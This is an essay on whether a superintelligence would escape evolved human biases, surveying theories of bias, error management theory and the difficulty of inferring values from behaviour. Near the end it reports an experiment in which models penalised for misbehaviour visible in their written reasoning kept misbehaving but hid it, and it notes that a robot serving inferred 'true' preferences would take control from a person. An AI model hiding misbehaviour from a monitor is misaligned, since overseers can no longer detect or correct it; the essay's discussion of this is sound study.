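# Would a superintelligence be free of evolved human biases?

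## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every cognitive field, including physics, business and persuasion. Chess programs already greatly exceed grandmasters, but only at chess. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a superintelligence to be free of the biases that natural selection left in humans. They usually mean the pursuit of status, loyalty to one's own tribe against others, and a preference for small rewards now over much larger ones later. Many of them add that the machine would be capable of self-improvement, meaning that it could change its own design or build a successor to reach its goals better. People change themselves a little when they break a habit such as nail-biting, but a machine with access to its own code might change itself far more.

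### Three claims that travel together

The expectation combines a claim about origin, a claim about removal and a moral claim. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

The origin claim is that a machine that never evolved has no ancestral biases. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that an intelligent alien would almost certainly descend from creatures shaped by natural selection. Since selection is ruthlessly competitive, the alien might well share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for dominance. Optimists about AI reply that this reasoning does not apply to a digital mind.

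The removal claim is that a machine will find and correct whatever biases it starts with as it improves itself. This could be true even if the origin claim is false, because a machine might absorb every human bias from its training data and later correct them all.

The moral claim is that a mind without these biases would be wise and impartial. Neither starting without the biases nor removing them later guarantees this. The American football player Forrest Gregg once said that his coach, Vince Lombardi, treated everyone the same, like dogs. A review of Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* (2022) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* uses the remark to show that treating like cases alike is not enough for treating people well. A machine that cared only about railway timetables would also have no favourites among people, because it would not care about any of them. There is also some tension between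 the moral claim and the origin claim. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces the human ability to imagine being someone else to early humans who had to guess which neighbours were about to betray them and could use their own brains as a template. A machine that lacks tribalism because it lacks that ancestry may also lack the roots of sympathy.

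The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker make the origin claim about the urge to dominate. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) counters that systems which learn from human data generally take on the biases in those data. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for the removal claim. Its opponents include people who doubt the convergent rationality thesis, the idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an online essay, makes the moral claim. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reject it because they hold that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal value.

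### The vocabulary

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants because it helps to get something else. A woman who buys a train ticket to visit her sister values the visit terminally and the ticket instrumentally. If her sister came to her instead, the woman would no longer want the ticket.

Fitness is success in leaving copies of one's genes, or of whatever else passes from one generation to the next. A dandelion that spreads its seeds across a lawn is fitter than one that is mown before it flowers. Fitness explains many human wants, but it is not itself one of them. A taste for sugar helped people survive when sugar was scarce, but people eat cake because they like the taste, not in order to leave descendants.

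A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that an observer can describe an agent as choosing the available outcome with the highest number. If a diner prefers pizza to pasta and pasta to salad, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe her choices. If she also prefers salad to pizza, no set of numbers works, because pizza would need both a higher and a lower number than salad. Her preferences then lack coherence, meaning that they contradict one another and no single utility function fits them.

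A heuristic is a rule for judging or choosing that takes little effort and works well enough in the conditions that shaped it. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), which set out a research programme on heuristics and biases, begins with an example from eyesight. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This rule is somewhat valid because more distant objects in any one scene look less sharp. However, people who rely on it overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when it is good. These predictable errors from using the heuristic are biases.

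### Bias as departure from a standard

A bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard. The word comes from the English game of bowls. According to Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, makers weighted one side of the ball with lead, so it rolled in a curve, and players called this lopsidedness its bias. The standard here is the straight line the ball would otherwise have taken. The departure has to be systematic, so a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased, but one whose readings vary at random is only unreliable.

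Kelly defines bias as "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in Kishore's 2024 review of *Bias*). Kelly distinguishes a neutral sense of the word, in which a coin can be biased, from a pejorative sense, in which a referee can be. In the pejorative sense, the norm must be genuine, meaning that people ought to follow it.

On a rival account, a bias need not be a departure from anything. Johnson, one of its main defenders, starts in *Varieties of Bias* (2024) from the fact that evidence nearly always fits more than one conclusion. The image on the retina is flat, and many different solid scenes could have produced it. The visual system settles on one partly by relying on a built-in assumption that light comes from above. On Johnson's functional account, a bias is whatever narrows the options in this way. The assumption about light works well outdoors but misleads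 people looking at shaded circles on a printed page. Learning algorithms need something similar. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a program could not generalise from its examples without "inductive biases", assumptions that go beyond the data.

If "bias" has Johnson's meaning, the claim about superintelligence is false, because any mind that learns from limited evidence needs biases. People who make the claim must therefore mean something closer to Kelly's sense.

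Kelly's account faces counterexamples. Someone who always makes the same mistake in long division departs systematically from the rules of arithmetic, yet few people would call him biased. The *Notre Dame* reviewer adds the example of a basketball referee who calls the same wrong foul against both teams and seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly replies that he is sharpening a useful concept, not trying to match every use of the word. Berker's *Comments on Kelly* (2025) attacks the neutral sense of "bias" that Kelly relies on to answer such counterexamples. This dispute matters less here than it does for the theory of bias, because a fixed error in long division tests whether self-improvement removes errors just as well as a prejudice does. However the dispute is resolved, anyone who alleges a bias should still name the standard. Whether an agent ought to meet that standard can stay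 open until someone argues that it should.

Because bias is relative to a standard, a mind's standards affect which of its own biases it can discover. Psychologists have found that people readily see bias in others but rarely in themselves. Kelly's explanation, as Johnson reports it, is that people judge everyone's conduct by their own norms and find that their own conduct fits, while other people's often does not. A machine that inspected itself would likewise notice only departures from standards that it already accepted or had some reason to try out.

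### Four standards and one nervous walker

Suppose a woman jumps back whenever she sees a curved stick on a path. She does this forty times in a summer and never meets a snake. Whether she is biased depends on which of four standards one applies.

By the standard of *accuracy*, she is biased if she mistakes the sticks for snakes, since her beliefs are then repeatedly wrong in the same direction. Much of Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper uses this standard. In one experiment it describes, people read short personality sketches and judged whether each man was an engineer or a lawyer. Some had been told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the group held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes's rule, the odds that a man is an engineer equal the odds before anyone reads the sketch, multiplied by how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer.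 Both sets of readers saw the same sketches, so the second factor cancels out, and the odds in the first condition should be about 5.44 times those in the second, which is (70/30) ÷ (30/70). The two sets of readers gave essentially the same answers. Without a sketch, people correctly put the chance that a man was an engineer at 70 per cent in the first condition and 30 per cent in the second. Those answers were still right for a man named Dick, whose sketch contained nothing relevant to his profession, but readers put the chance that he was an engineer at 50 per cent in both conditions.

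The walker may be doing very well by the standard of *fitness*. Suppose that a snakebite reduces fitness a hundred times as much as a needless jump, and let *p* be the chance that the thing on the path is a snake. Jumping is better on average whenever 100 × *p* is greater than 1 × (1 − *p*), which means whenever *p* is above 1/101, or roughly one per cent. An animal that follows this rule will often jump at sticks, but it will leave more offspring than a calmer rival. Haselton and Nettle, in *The Paranoid Optimist*, apply this reasoning, which they call error management theory, to biases that range from judging when an approaching object will hit to forecasting one's social future. Where one kind of mistake harmed our ancestors more than the other, selection should have favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful mistake. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, conclude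 that demonstrating a bias does not by itself demonstrate a flaw. A walker who thought "almost certainly a stick" and jumped anyway would satisfy both accuracy and fitness. The two standards conflict when a mind produces the safe behaviour by means of a false belief.

*Coherence* of choice is a separate test, which requires that a single utility function could fit all of an agent's choices. The walker passes it however much she dislikes snakes, as long as her caution is steady. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, found it easy to produce choices that fail the test. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73 per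 cent. Combined, they give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3 per cent chose, gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, so it is $10 better either way. When the researchers offered the two combined gambles directly to another 86 people, all of them picked the better one.

The best-known result in the same paper concerns a disease that threatens 600 lives. When one group was told that a programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Only 22 per cent of a second group preferred the same programme when told that 400 people would die under it, although the options were identical. Because different people answered the two versions, the experiment does not show that any individual was inconsistent, but if the two groups were alike,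 at least half of the people in them would have changed their choice with the wording.

The last standard is *the agent's own ends*. If the walker wants above all to avoid being bitten and lives in snake country, her jumpiness serves her. If she walks in a city park to calm her nerves, it defeats her purpose. Behaviour that looks foolish from outside can pass this test. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi give the example of programs that learn by trial and error and take random actions on purpose, because exploring brings them more reward later. They also point out that a language model, a system trained to predict text, can appear irrational because people judge it by a measure that differs from its training goal. A model that reproduces a common human blunder may be predicting human text exactly as it should. (Whether a training goal is the system's own end is a further question.)

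The standards can conflict, so it may be impossible to be free from bias by all of them at once. Kishore reports that Kelly accepts a similar point about norms, that complying with one sometimes requires departing from another. The claims about superintelligence also rely on different standards. The origin claim is about tendencies that once served fitness and that its advocates now criticize as inaccurate or self-defeating. The removal claim most naturally uses the standard of the agent's own ends, because a machine that modifies itself to reach its goals better has a direct motive to remove whatever obstructs them, but a motive to become accurate or coherent only as far as that helps. The moral claim needs a moral norm of impartiality and a reason to think that the machine would care about it, neither of which the four standards supply.

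### What "necessarily" demands

People often say that a superintelligence would *necessarily* be free of bias, but claims of necessity are easy to misread. The *Notre Dame* reviewer gives the example "What you know must be true". This is correct if it means that, necessarily, whatever someone knows is true, but wrong if it means that whatever someone knows is a necessary truth, since people know things that could have been otherwise, such as yesterday's weather. Similarly, the strong claim about superintelligence is about the link between two properties. It says that in every possible case, a mind that has the intelligence lacks the biases.

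A single counterexample refutes a claim of that form. It must be a possible superintelligence, but it doesn't have to be likely or something anybody plans to build. It must be biased by whichever standard the claim names. It must also be stable, meaning that it stays biased after every opportunity to improve itself; otherwise a defender of the removal claim can answer that the bias is temporary. One candidate is a mind that is brilliant at everything else but has a fixed false conviction and a strong aversion to re-examining it. If such a mind could exist, the strong claim is false.

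One could make the strong claim true by definition by refusing to call anything a superintelligence until it is unbiased, but we would then learn nothing about machines from it. The ordinary definition does not require perfection, just as a quartz watch can keep far better time than a sundial and still run a second fast every day. Kelly remarks that "intelligence is no guarantee against bias" and gives the example of Plato, who, when asked who has true courage, answered that it was the philosophers. This observation is about people, who cannot rewrite their own brains, so it does not count against the removal claim, but it does show that the connection between intelligence and impartiality needs an argument.

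The weak claim is that most superintelligences would lose their biases. A single counterexample would not refute it, just as one healthy ninety-year-old smoker does not refute the finding that smoking shortens lives. Judging it requires evidence about how training shapes AI systems, which systems competition rewards, and whether known biases shrink as models become more capable. It also requires specifying which group "most" refers to, because a bias could be rare among all possible minds but common among the ones companies actually build, if those companies all start from text that humans wrote.

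## Whether a bias can be told apart from the value it serves

The removal claim assumes that a mind's ends are separate from the faults in how it pursues them, so that it can discard the faults and keep the ends. The two can be hard to separate, as with the nervous walker on the snake path. Whether her jumping is a fault depends on how much she minds being bitten.

### False alarms worth having

A household with a smoke alarm faces the same problem as the walker, but its errors are easier to count. If ignoring a real fire does 100 units of harm and going outside for nothing does 1, leaving is the better choice whenever the chance of a fire is above 1 in 101, the same threshold as for jumping at the snake. Suppose the alarm sounds 1,000 times, with a 2 per cent chance of a fire each time. About 20 of these will be fires and 980 will be false alarms. A household that always leaves suffers 980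 units of harm, while one that always stays suffers 2,000, so leaving is correct even though 98 per cent of the alarms are false.

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies this reasoning to the body's defences. Pain, anxiety, vomiting and coughing usually do little harm, but failing to respond to a real danger can be catastrophic, so a well-regulated body will often respond when there is no danger. The paper adds that better information can make false alarms rarer without any loss of safety. A superintelligence would presumably be much better than people at telling a fire from burnt toast, so it would have fewer false alarms. However, this skill would not change the ratio of 100 to 1, which depends on what the household stands to lose and how much it cares.

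A bias can go in either direction. In Haselton and Nettle's model, if one object in ten is a snake and a bite is no worse than a needless jump, the best rule is biased against seeing snakes. If a bite is 50 times worse, an animal should jump even at a shape that a stick is over five times as likely as a snake to produce. A mind can also tell signals apart well and still be biased. Haselton and Buss found that men and women agreed closely about which courtship signals showed more sexual interest, with correlations above 0.90, yet the men overestimated how interested women were. Sharper perception would not necessarily have corrected that overestimate.

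### Biased acts and biased beliefs

The household in the example correctly believes that the chance of a fire is 2 per cent and leaves anyway. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) criticises error management theory for blurring the difference between belief and behaviour, because Haselton and Nettle count someone as adopting a belief if he merely behaves as though it were true. McKay and Efferson call behaviour biased if one sort of error is more frequent than the other, and beliefs biased if they depart systematically from those that Bayes's rule would produce from the same evidence.

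Behaviour can be extremely biased even when the beliefs behind it are perfect. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) describes a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of winning $10,000 and a 99 per cent chance of losing $1. The gamble is worth $99.01 on average, so a person should take it, despite nearly always losing a dollar. If one error is *z* times as harmful as another, it makes sense to guard against the more harmful one once its probability exceeds 1/(1 + *z*). That threshold is a half when the errors are equally harmful, a quarter when *z* is 3 and a tenth when *z* is 9. Most of the fall happens at low values of *z*, so even a modest difference in harm can produce behaviour that looks strange to an observer.

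As an example of a false belief that selection might favour, Haselton and Nettle point to John Neuhoff's finding that people judge a sound that is getting louder to be closer than one that is fading at the same distance. Rising loudness usually means that something is approaching, and it is better to brace too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and brace early on purpose. A distorted estimate is an advantage only if something prevents an accurate one, for instance because the neural circuitry for it would take too many resources. They argue that the theory needs to assume such a constraint and had not stated it. They also note that this assumption fits awkwardly with the view, common among evolutionary psychologists, that the mind consists of many specialised modules, since selection could then tune each module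 separately.

If a shortage of circuitry causes the distorted beliefs that error management theory explains, those beliefs are good candidates for removal in a superintelligence, because a larger or faster mind might escape that shortage. The biased behaviour would remain. For example, a walker who learned the true frequency of snakes but still dreaded a bite would keep jumping at sticks.

An observer who saw only the jumping could not tell which walker she was watching. McKay and Efferson show that at least three changes in a mind would make someone avoid the worse error more often: a stronger belief that the danger is present, a higher estimate of how much worse that error is, and greater confidence that it is worse at all. Infinitely many combinations of the three would have the same effect, including some in which one change goes in the opposite direction and the others outweigh it.

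Experiments can help tell a bias apart from the value it serves, but it is easy to design one that does not. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett asked people to forage on a computer and predict whether the next spot would hold fruit. The players guessed as if fruit came in clumps, although it was distributed at random. Every correct guess earned the same amount, so unequal payoffs could not explain the pattern, and the players seemed to have a false belief. But when fruit is random, every way of guessing earns the same on average. As McKay and Efferson point out, even a player who knew the sequence was random had no reason to avoid guessing as if fruit came in clumps.

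Efferson and colleagues later tested how unequal losses and biased beliefs affect choices in the same experiment. When one error led to a larger loss than the other, participants made the less harmful error more often. A prompt meant to activate a supposed evolved bias, the tendency to see some agent behind events, had no detectable effect on their choices. The experiment tested only one prompt for one bias, and according to the researchers' own model, a weak bias would be hard to detect in behaviour. Still, the results give some reason to ask what a person stands to lose before concluding that she believes something false.

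### The taste for sugar

In error management theory, a mistake is harmful to the extent that it reduces the number of offspring, but the walker cares about pain and spoiled holidays. The taste for sugar shows how these two standards came to differ. Among our fruit-eating ancestors, those who liked sweetness more ate riper fruit, got more energy and left more offspring. Sweetness was easy to detect, and a liking for it led to these benefits reliably enough.

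The liking for sweetness began as a means to fitness but has become a terminal value for the person. An instrumental desire goes away when it no longer serves its purpose, as the traveller's desire for a train ticket did once her sister came to her. People who know that a diet drink contains almost no energy still drink it for the sweetness, which has lost the only use that selection favoured it for. More generally, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness. A squirrel can bury nuts because it has a tendency to do so, without planning for the winter or for its descendants.

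In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that when a person's interests conflict with those of her genes, a rational person should side with herself. A gene has no wishes, so its "interests" are only shorthand for whatever gets it copied. A couple who use contraception so that they can travel, for example, serve their own interests at the expense of their genes.

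Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, object to attempts to explain biases away by showing that every apparent irrationality was the best policy in some ancestral environment. They argue that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

However, we cannot sort a mind's tendencies into biases and values using Stanovich's distinction alone. Parental love serves genes well, yet few parents would call it a bias imposed by their genes. We must already know a woman's interests to decide that her craving for cake works against them while her love for her son does not. An obvious way to learn her interests is to watch what she does.

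### One choice, three minds

Armstrong and Mindermann examine what such observation could reveal. They describe an agent as a *reward function*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer must infer both parts from the behaviour alone.

Suppose that Mia takes $50 today when she could have had $100 next year. Any of the following minds would make that choice.

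| Mind | Value of $50 today | Value of $100 next year | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner, impatient values | 50 | 40 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| Biased planner, patient values | 50 | 100 | Multiplies the value of anything delayed by 0.4, then takes the higher result |
| Anti-rational planner, reversed values | −50 | −40 | Takes the option with the lower value |

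A friend who wanted to help Mia would have to act differently in each of these three cases. If she is rational and impatient, he should leave her alone. If she is patient but biased, he should help her lock the money away until next year. If her values are reversed, she dislikes money and keeps choosing what she dislikes, so he should give her neither sum.

Watching Mia for longer would rule out some versions of these minds, but none of the three types. If she turned down $50 today for $120 next year, for example, the numbers in the table would need adjusting. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an observer knew what an agent would do in every possible situation, any reward function would still be compatible with that knowledge. A planner could produce any given behaviour while ignoring the reward function, so it could be combined with any values.

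Asking Mia what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. If she had reversed values and an anti-rational planner, she would still say that she likes money.

The result differs from a more familiar limit on what choices reveal. Doubling all of Mia's values, or adding ten to each, would change neither her choices nor her order of preference, so the difference wouldn't matter to a helper. Here, the values that fit her choices can be complete opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show how bad this could be for a helper who assumes nothing about the planner. A policy's regret is how far its result falls short of the best possible one. Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function would give it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. They compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what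 ought to be from what is without a further premise.

### Why the simplest pair is the wrong one

The paper's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, does not help us reject the explanation that Mia hates money and perversely pursues it anyway. Nobody believes this explanation, and a scientist would normally use the razor to reject it.

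Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function yields the agent's behaviour, so any pair that fits contains a full description of that behaviour and can't be much shorter than the shortest such description. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. In one, Mia wants nothing and the planner just lists what she does. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does, which makes her perfectly rational at every moment.

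The sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to contain information that the behaviour does not supply. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for various goods. A sensible account of those people would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify what counts as rational where human judgments differ, as they do between cultures, within them and from one day to the next. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their argument as a conjecture. They could hardly prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and finding one would come close to solving the whole problem.

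The argument about reversed values is firmer. Reversing both the values and the planner in any pair, however sensible, leaves the behaviour unchanged and lengthens the program only by the few characters needed for two minus signs. We therefore cannot tell what someone wants from its exact opposite by preferring shorter programs.

An odd programming language could give the sensible pair a very short code, such as "0", but to choose that language, one would already have to know which pair was sensible. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the absurd pairs can also run quickly. Some people have proposed requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the pairs above but allows mixtures of them, such as one in which Mia wants nothing half the time and wants exactly what she does the other half.

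In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a video service that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day. The chance that a user watches the video to the end depends on how well it matches five of her tastes, such as genre, and five of her weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. The formula treats both kinds of match the same way, so swapping the two lists would not change the viewing figures. The lists differ only because the modellers decided that users benefit from videos that match their tastes and not from videos that match their weaknesses.

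That decision made a large difference to the users. A service that had both lists and chose videos to get them watched succeeded about 77 per cent of the time, but its users were worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of about −2.4. A service that always picked the video best suited to the user's tastes got only 46 per cent of its choices watched to the end, but its users scored about +3. These figures show that a system can predict people very well and still serve them badly, but they do not estimate the harm that any real service does, because the modellers chose the scales.

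Armstrong and Mindermann call a premise that fills this gap a *normative assumption*. It states what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong list several kinds. Some are so obvious that programmers may rely on them without noticing, for example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others rank a person's preferences, such as by placing moral values above tastes, or describe how she would like to change, such as by losing her unconscious prejudices.

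### Past the doughnut shop

With enough assumptions of this kind, a program can infer biases and preferences together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built one for a small simulated town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one episode, Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes a doughnut shop, and at the last moment goes in for doughnuts. This route makes little sense whichever food she prefers, because the other doughnut shop was closer. It makes sense if she set out for the café without foreseeing that nearby doughnuts would tempt her. In another episode, Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the temptation.

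The program compares many possible agents, which differ in how much they like each place, what they believe about which shops are open, how steeply they discount delayed rewards, whether they foresee their own temptations and how erratically they choose. It then uses Bayes's rule to weight each agent by how likely that agent would be to take the observed route. By this method, Alice either chooses very erratically or fails to foresee temptation. In the second case she must like the café more than the doughnuts, since she set off towards it, but not so much more that she could walk past them.

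The researchers compared the program with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw one of the two routes after two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation or Beth avoided it. In the second experiment, 71 people saw one of the routes without that history and wrote their own explanations. More of them suggested that the agent didn't know which shops were open or liked one doughnut shop better. People explained the same walk as weakness of will or as a plain preference depending on what they already knew. The program's three most probable explanations were also the three that people gave most often.

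The third experiment was the closest to Mia's case. An agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's long route. A program that assumed no inconsistency over time inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts, and could account for the café visit only as a random slip. The full program estimated a 59 per cent probability that the agent really preferred the café. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent, plus or minus seven points, agreed that the agent preferred the café. That range includes an even split, so the experiment is better evidence that people find such cases ambiguous than that they recognise a preference for the café despite the doughnuts.

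Evans and colleagues obtained these answers by excluding most of the minds that Armstrong and Mindermann allow. Every agent in their program is more likely to choose an option the more value it expects from it, which rules out the anti-rational planner and the planner that ignores values. The program also treats all discounting as a distortion in planning, so a person's real preferences are the ones she would have if delay made no difference. This excludes the possibility that Mia is rational and simply cares more about today than about next year. These assumptions are reasonable for choices about lunch, but the researchers built them into the program rather than inferring them from people's behavior.

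Agreement with human judges cannot confirm these assumptions either. Evans and colleagues assumed that people are good at reading one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations, and they named finding a different standard as a priority for later work. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers as well as machines. If people mostly agree about who is giving in to temptation, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These assumptions may well be good ones about other people, but they might not fit an artificial mind with a different history.

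### The economist's inner agent

Economists have faced a version of this problem. Much of welfare economics judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which works only if those preferences are stable. Thoma (2020), discussing the work of the economist Robert Sugden, explains that behavioural research has found that people often choose differently when the context changes, even in ways that do not seem relevant to the choice. For example, a diner choosing between cake and fruit may take whichever is at the front of the counter.

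A common response is to treat such departures from rational choice theory as mistakes, and to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification and reject it. They argue that it depends on picturing each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which distorts what the inner agent wants and which the economist has to look past. They find this picture implausible both as psychology and as philosophy.

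If an item's position on the counter affects what the diner chooses, an economist can remove that effect and see what preference remains. She may have a settled preference for fruit that the display sometimes overrides. But she may have only a mild liking for both options and a habit of taking what is in front of her. She need not have made any error of reasoning, and correct reasoning would not tell her which to like more. In that case she has no hidden preference to recover, and any that an economist reported would be invented.

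Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) wrote *On the Econ within* in reply to a critical comment by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, and acknowledged there that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing two ideas of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how someone reasons, and it suggests a hidden reasoner who would do it properly. Structural rationality concerns whether someone's attitudes are consistent with each other. An economist who uses the structural idea can look for a consistent version of a person's preferences without supposing that a hidden reasoner inside that person already has them.

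This removes the inner agent, but consistency alone doesn't determine which preference to keep. The diner's preferences would be consistent if she always ranked cake first or always ranked fruit first. Choosing between these repairs requires a further premise, such as that health matters more than pleasure or that her considered opinions outrank her impulses. Purification therefore requires normative assumptions, just as the program in the simulated town does.

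Whoever identifies someone's "true" preferences gains a reason to overrule her actual choices. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her. If the robot had mistaken one of her values for a bias, it would take control to pursue something she never wanted.

### Reading the source code

A machine could inspect its own workings, which might put it in a better position than an economist to tell a bias from a value. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with a hand of poker. A player has a full house and will lose only if her opponent holds the two remaining tens. That is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the betting and makes both players show their cards. She may be calling because she wants to win money and has judged from the cards that she probably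 will. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he probably has the better hand. The two motives are opposites, but both lead her to call.

Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of the player. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The second estimates that chance from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could read the program would seem to know at once whether she wanted the money or the man she was playing against.

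They add the condition that the names in the program must mean what they appear to mean. A programmer can attach the name "chance of winning" to any number. If the number with that name in the second program actually tracked the player's chance of losing, the program would describe a player who wanted to win. One could check this by tracing what makes the number rise and fall, for instance by changing the cards while keeping the opponent's manner the same. This is feasible for a seven-line program, and perhaps for much larger ones. The theorem about planners and rewards concerns only behaviour. It does not show that the inner workings leave every interpretation open, and reading the code can rule out many planner-reward pairs that fit the observed behaviour.

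It does not rule them all out. A program might compute a number labelled "reward" for each available action and always take the action with the lowest number. Going by the label, the program constantly defeats its own purposes. Most programmers would say that the label is wrong and the number is really a penalty. They are surely right, but their verdict depends on the principle that a system values whatever its choices tend to bring about. If that principle were applied strictly, nothing would count as a bias. Mia's choices tend to bring about $50 today, so that would be what she values. A more moderate principle is that a system is fairly good, though not perfect, at getting what it values, but the code doesn't specify how good.

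Suppose a machine shares Mia's impatience because it scores each option by multiplying the amount of money by a weight that shrinks with delay, then picks the highest score. The machine can know the exact weight, why its programmers put it there and every choice it will ever cause. Yet the weight might still be either part of what the machine values, as in the first row of the table, or a flaw in how it plans, as in the second, because the same line of code implements both.

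Another part of the machine might monitor the first and register the weight as an error, but trusting the monitor over the part it monitors is another normative assumption. People seem to have a similar monitor, and it can be the faulty part. Evans and colleagues mention a smoker who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette, and here it is natural to side with the wish to quit. But a woman with anorexia may regard her hunger as a temptation and her refusal to eat as self-control. Trusting whatever the agent would conclude after ideal reflection is also a normative assumption.

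Biases and values are also hard to tell apart in present AI systems, because these systems do not have a separate, labelled part for each function. Developers often use a reward signal to adjust a network during training, but the trained network need not contain anything that computes this signal. The signal explains the network's tendencies, much as evolutionary fitness explains the human taste for sugar. It does not follow that the network has reward as a goal, just as a child who eats a sweet need not be trying to increase their fitness.

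A self-improving machine could start work without settling any of this, as long as it had some procedure for scoring proposed changes to itself. Whatever that procedure protected would in practice serve as the machine's values. If the procedure counted all dates equally, the delay weight would register as a fault and the machine would have a reason to remove it, but not if the procedure applied the same weight when scoring changes. Two machines that had made exactly the same choices until then could therefore disagree about whether their impatience was a bias, and each would be correct by its own standard.

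## Whether an artificial mind would start without ancestral biases

Many people expect AI systems to lack human biases such as status rivalry, tribalism and impatience. The usual argument is that these biases come from natural selection, which did not produce AI systems.

The argument that an artificial mind would lack human biases because it did not evolve needs a further premise, that only natural selection could give a mind these biases. Natural selection gave birds their wings, but aeroplanes have wings without it. The further premise is false if a machine can pick up the biases by learning from people or by being copied from a human brain. If AI systems compete to be copied, the premise that they are not products of selection may also become false.

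### Why flattering beliefs evolved

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in 2001, holding that self-serving beliefs evolve in social organisms that deceive one another imperfectly. Suppose a mediocre hunter wants to lead his band. If he could lie perfectly, he would do best to know his true ability while claiming to be the finest hunter. But his neighbours catch some liars, so he will persuade more of them if he sincerely overrates himself. Over many generations, selection favours people who think too well of themselves.

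This explanation shows why an accurate belief would not work just as well, which is what McKay and Efferson demanded of error management theory. It also suggests that a machine might be different, because if it was never selected for its success in persuading suspicious people, it does not have this reason to overrate itself.

However, the explanation depends on the hunter's situation rather than on his being an animal. Developers could put an AI system in a similar situation by rewarding it for satisfying people who inspect its reasoning. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Hiding something from an inspector is different from believing one's own propaganda, but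 both can arise because an audience can partly see what one is thinking.

### Drives and habits of judgement

The origin argument is more convincing for drives than for habits of judgement. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, starts from the fact that living things die unless they keep feeding and repairing themselves. Natural selection has given them what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can harm it. A language model has no metabolism to maintain, and its goals come from the user's prompt. Heylighen concludes that it has no drive of its own towards self-preservation, dominance or competition for resources.

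Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, similarly distinguishes between two things that people call goals. An evolved creature has drives that persist across situations and are tied to a sense of self and an impulse to survive, while a programmed system has narrow targets that depend on the task. Boudry says that a language model sits idle when nobody is using it.

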